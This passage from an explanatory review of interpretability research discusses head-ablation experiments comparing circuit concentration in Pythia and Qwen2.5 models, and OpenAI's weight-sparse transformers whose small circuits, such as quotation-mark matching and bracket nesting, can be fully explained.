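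Venkatesh tested models on indirect object identification, induction on random repeated tokens, and recall of facts such as the capital of France. He removed heads one after another and counted how many it took to destroy 80 percent of a model's performance. He ran the fact test twice, once on the facts that the model being tested could recall and once on only the facts that every model in the family could recall.

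| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 (cannot do the task) | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 (8 in the text) | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The counts are lower for Qwen2.5 at every size. Within each family, they show no consistent trend with the number of parameters. As the Pythia models get larger, the count rises for induction and falls for the facts each model knows. These results are evidence against the idea that circuits spread over more heads as a model grows, but they are much weaker evidence for Venkatesh's own explanation.

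The families also differ in training data, training method and how they split text into tokens. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says a proper test would train matching models with and without grouped-query attention. *Not All Attention Is Equal* rates both kinds of attention 6 out of 10 for interpretability, but this doesn't test his claim either, because the score is one person's rating and depends mainly on which research tools exist.

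The counts also use different units. If several heads share their values, zeroing one set of values disables all of those heads. Six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B can therefore affect up to 42 heads, more than the 28 that Venkatesh removed from Pythia-6.9B. When the counts are expressed as shares of all the sets of values in a model, the Qwen2.5 induction circuits are no more concentrated than those in the two larger Pythia models. He had to remove 4 to 11 percent of the sets in the Qwen2.5 models and 3 to 6 percent in those two Pythia models.

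Venkatesh's text and table give different ablation counts for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The text describes a sudden change in how Qwen2.5 models recall facts, from eight ablations in the smallest model to one in the two larger ones, but the table lists one ablation for all three. If the table is right, the number of ablations stays the same as the models grow, and only the location of the most important head changes, from the fifth layer to the first.

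In both larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for names and the critical head for facts are in the first layer. Everything later in the network depends on that layer's output, so removing a head there may damage the model's processing of any text, much as jamming some of the chip's transistors stopped all three games. Venkatesh set the head's values to zero, a method that Wang and colleagues had avoided because it gave noisy results. Removing control heads in other layers did no harm, but this doesn't rule out general damage from removing the first-layer heads, because damage to a later layer has less of the network to spread through. He could have tested for general damage by checking whether the model still predicted ordinary text well without the head.

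Correctly identifying a head as essential does not explain what it does. Lieberum's team found a small group of essential heads in Chinchilla but could only partly predict how they would behave with new labels. A concentrated circuit is easier to monitor or switch off and gives researchers fewer parts to study, but it could be harder to interpret if one head performs functions that would otherwise be spread across many.

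### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested a more direct way to make circuits small. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, which discourages a network from spreading a concept over many neurons, as happens in superposition.

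They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do it well when mean ablation removed everything else. Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting text.

Some of the circuits were small enough to explain completely. In Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One sparse model uses two neurons in an early layer to choose the correct closing mark. One neuron is active for any quotation mark, and the other distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

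Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers realised that a longer text would dilute this average, and used that dilution to make the model close the wrong number of brackets.

When the researchers set more of the models' weights to zero without changing the total number of weights, circuits became simpler but the models got worse at predicting text. When they made the whole network larger, they could simplify the circuits and improve prediction at the same time. A larger network has more neurons, so a concept can have its own neuron while each neuron still has few connections. Among models trained this way, larger ones were easier to interpret than smaller ones of equal ability.

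So far, this method has kept circuits simple only in small models, with up to a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Current hardware is fastest when it multiplies full tables of numbers, and it gains little from scattered zeros. A commercial model built this way would therefore cost far too much at present.

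The researchers also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activity from one to the other. On some simple tasks, changing a concept in the sparse model changed the dense model's behaviour in the expected direction. If this worked for larger models, a company could keep its efficient model and study the sparse copy. Researchers would still have to show that the copy reaches its answers in the same way as the original.
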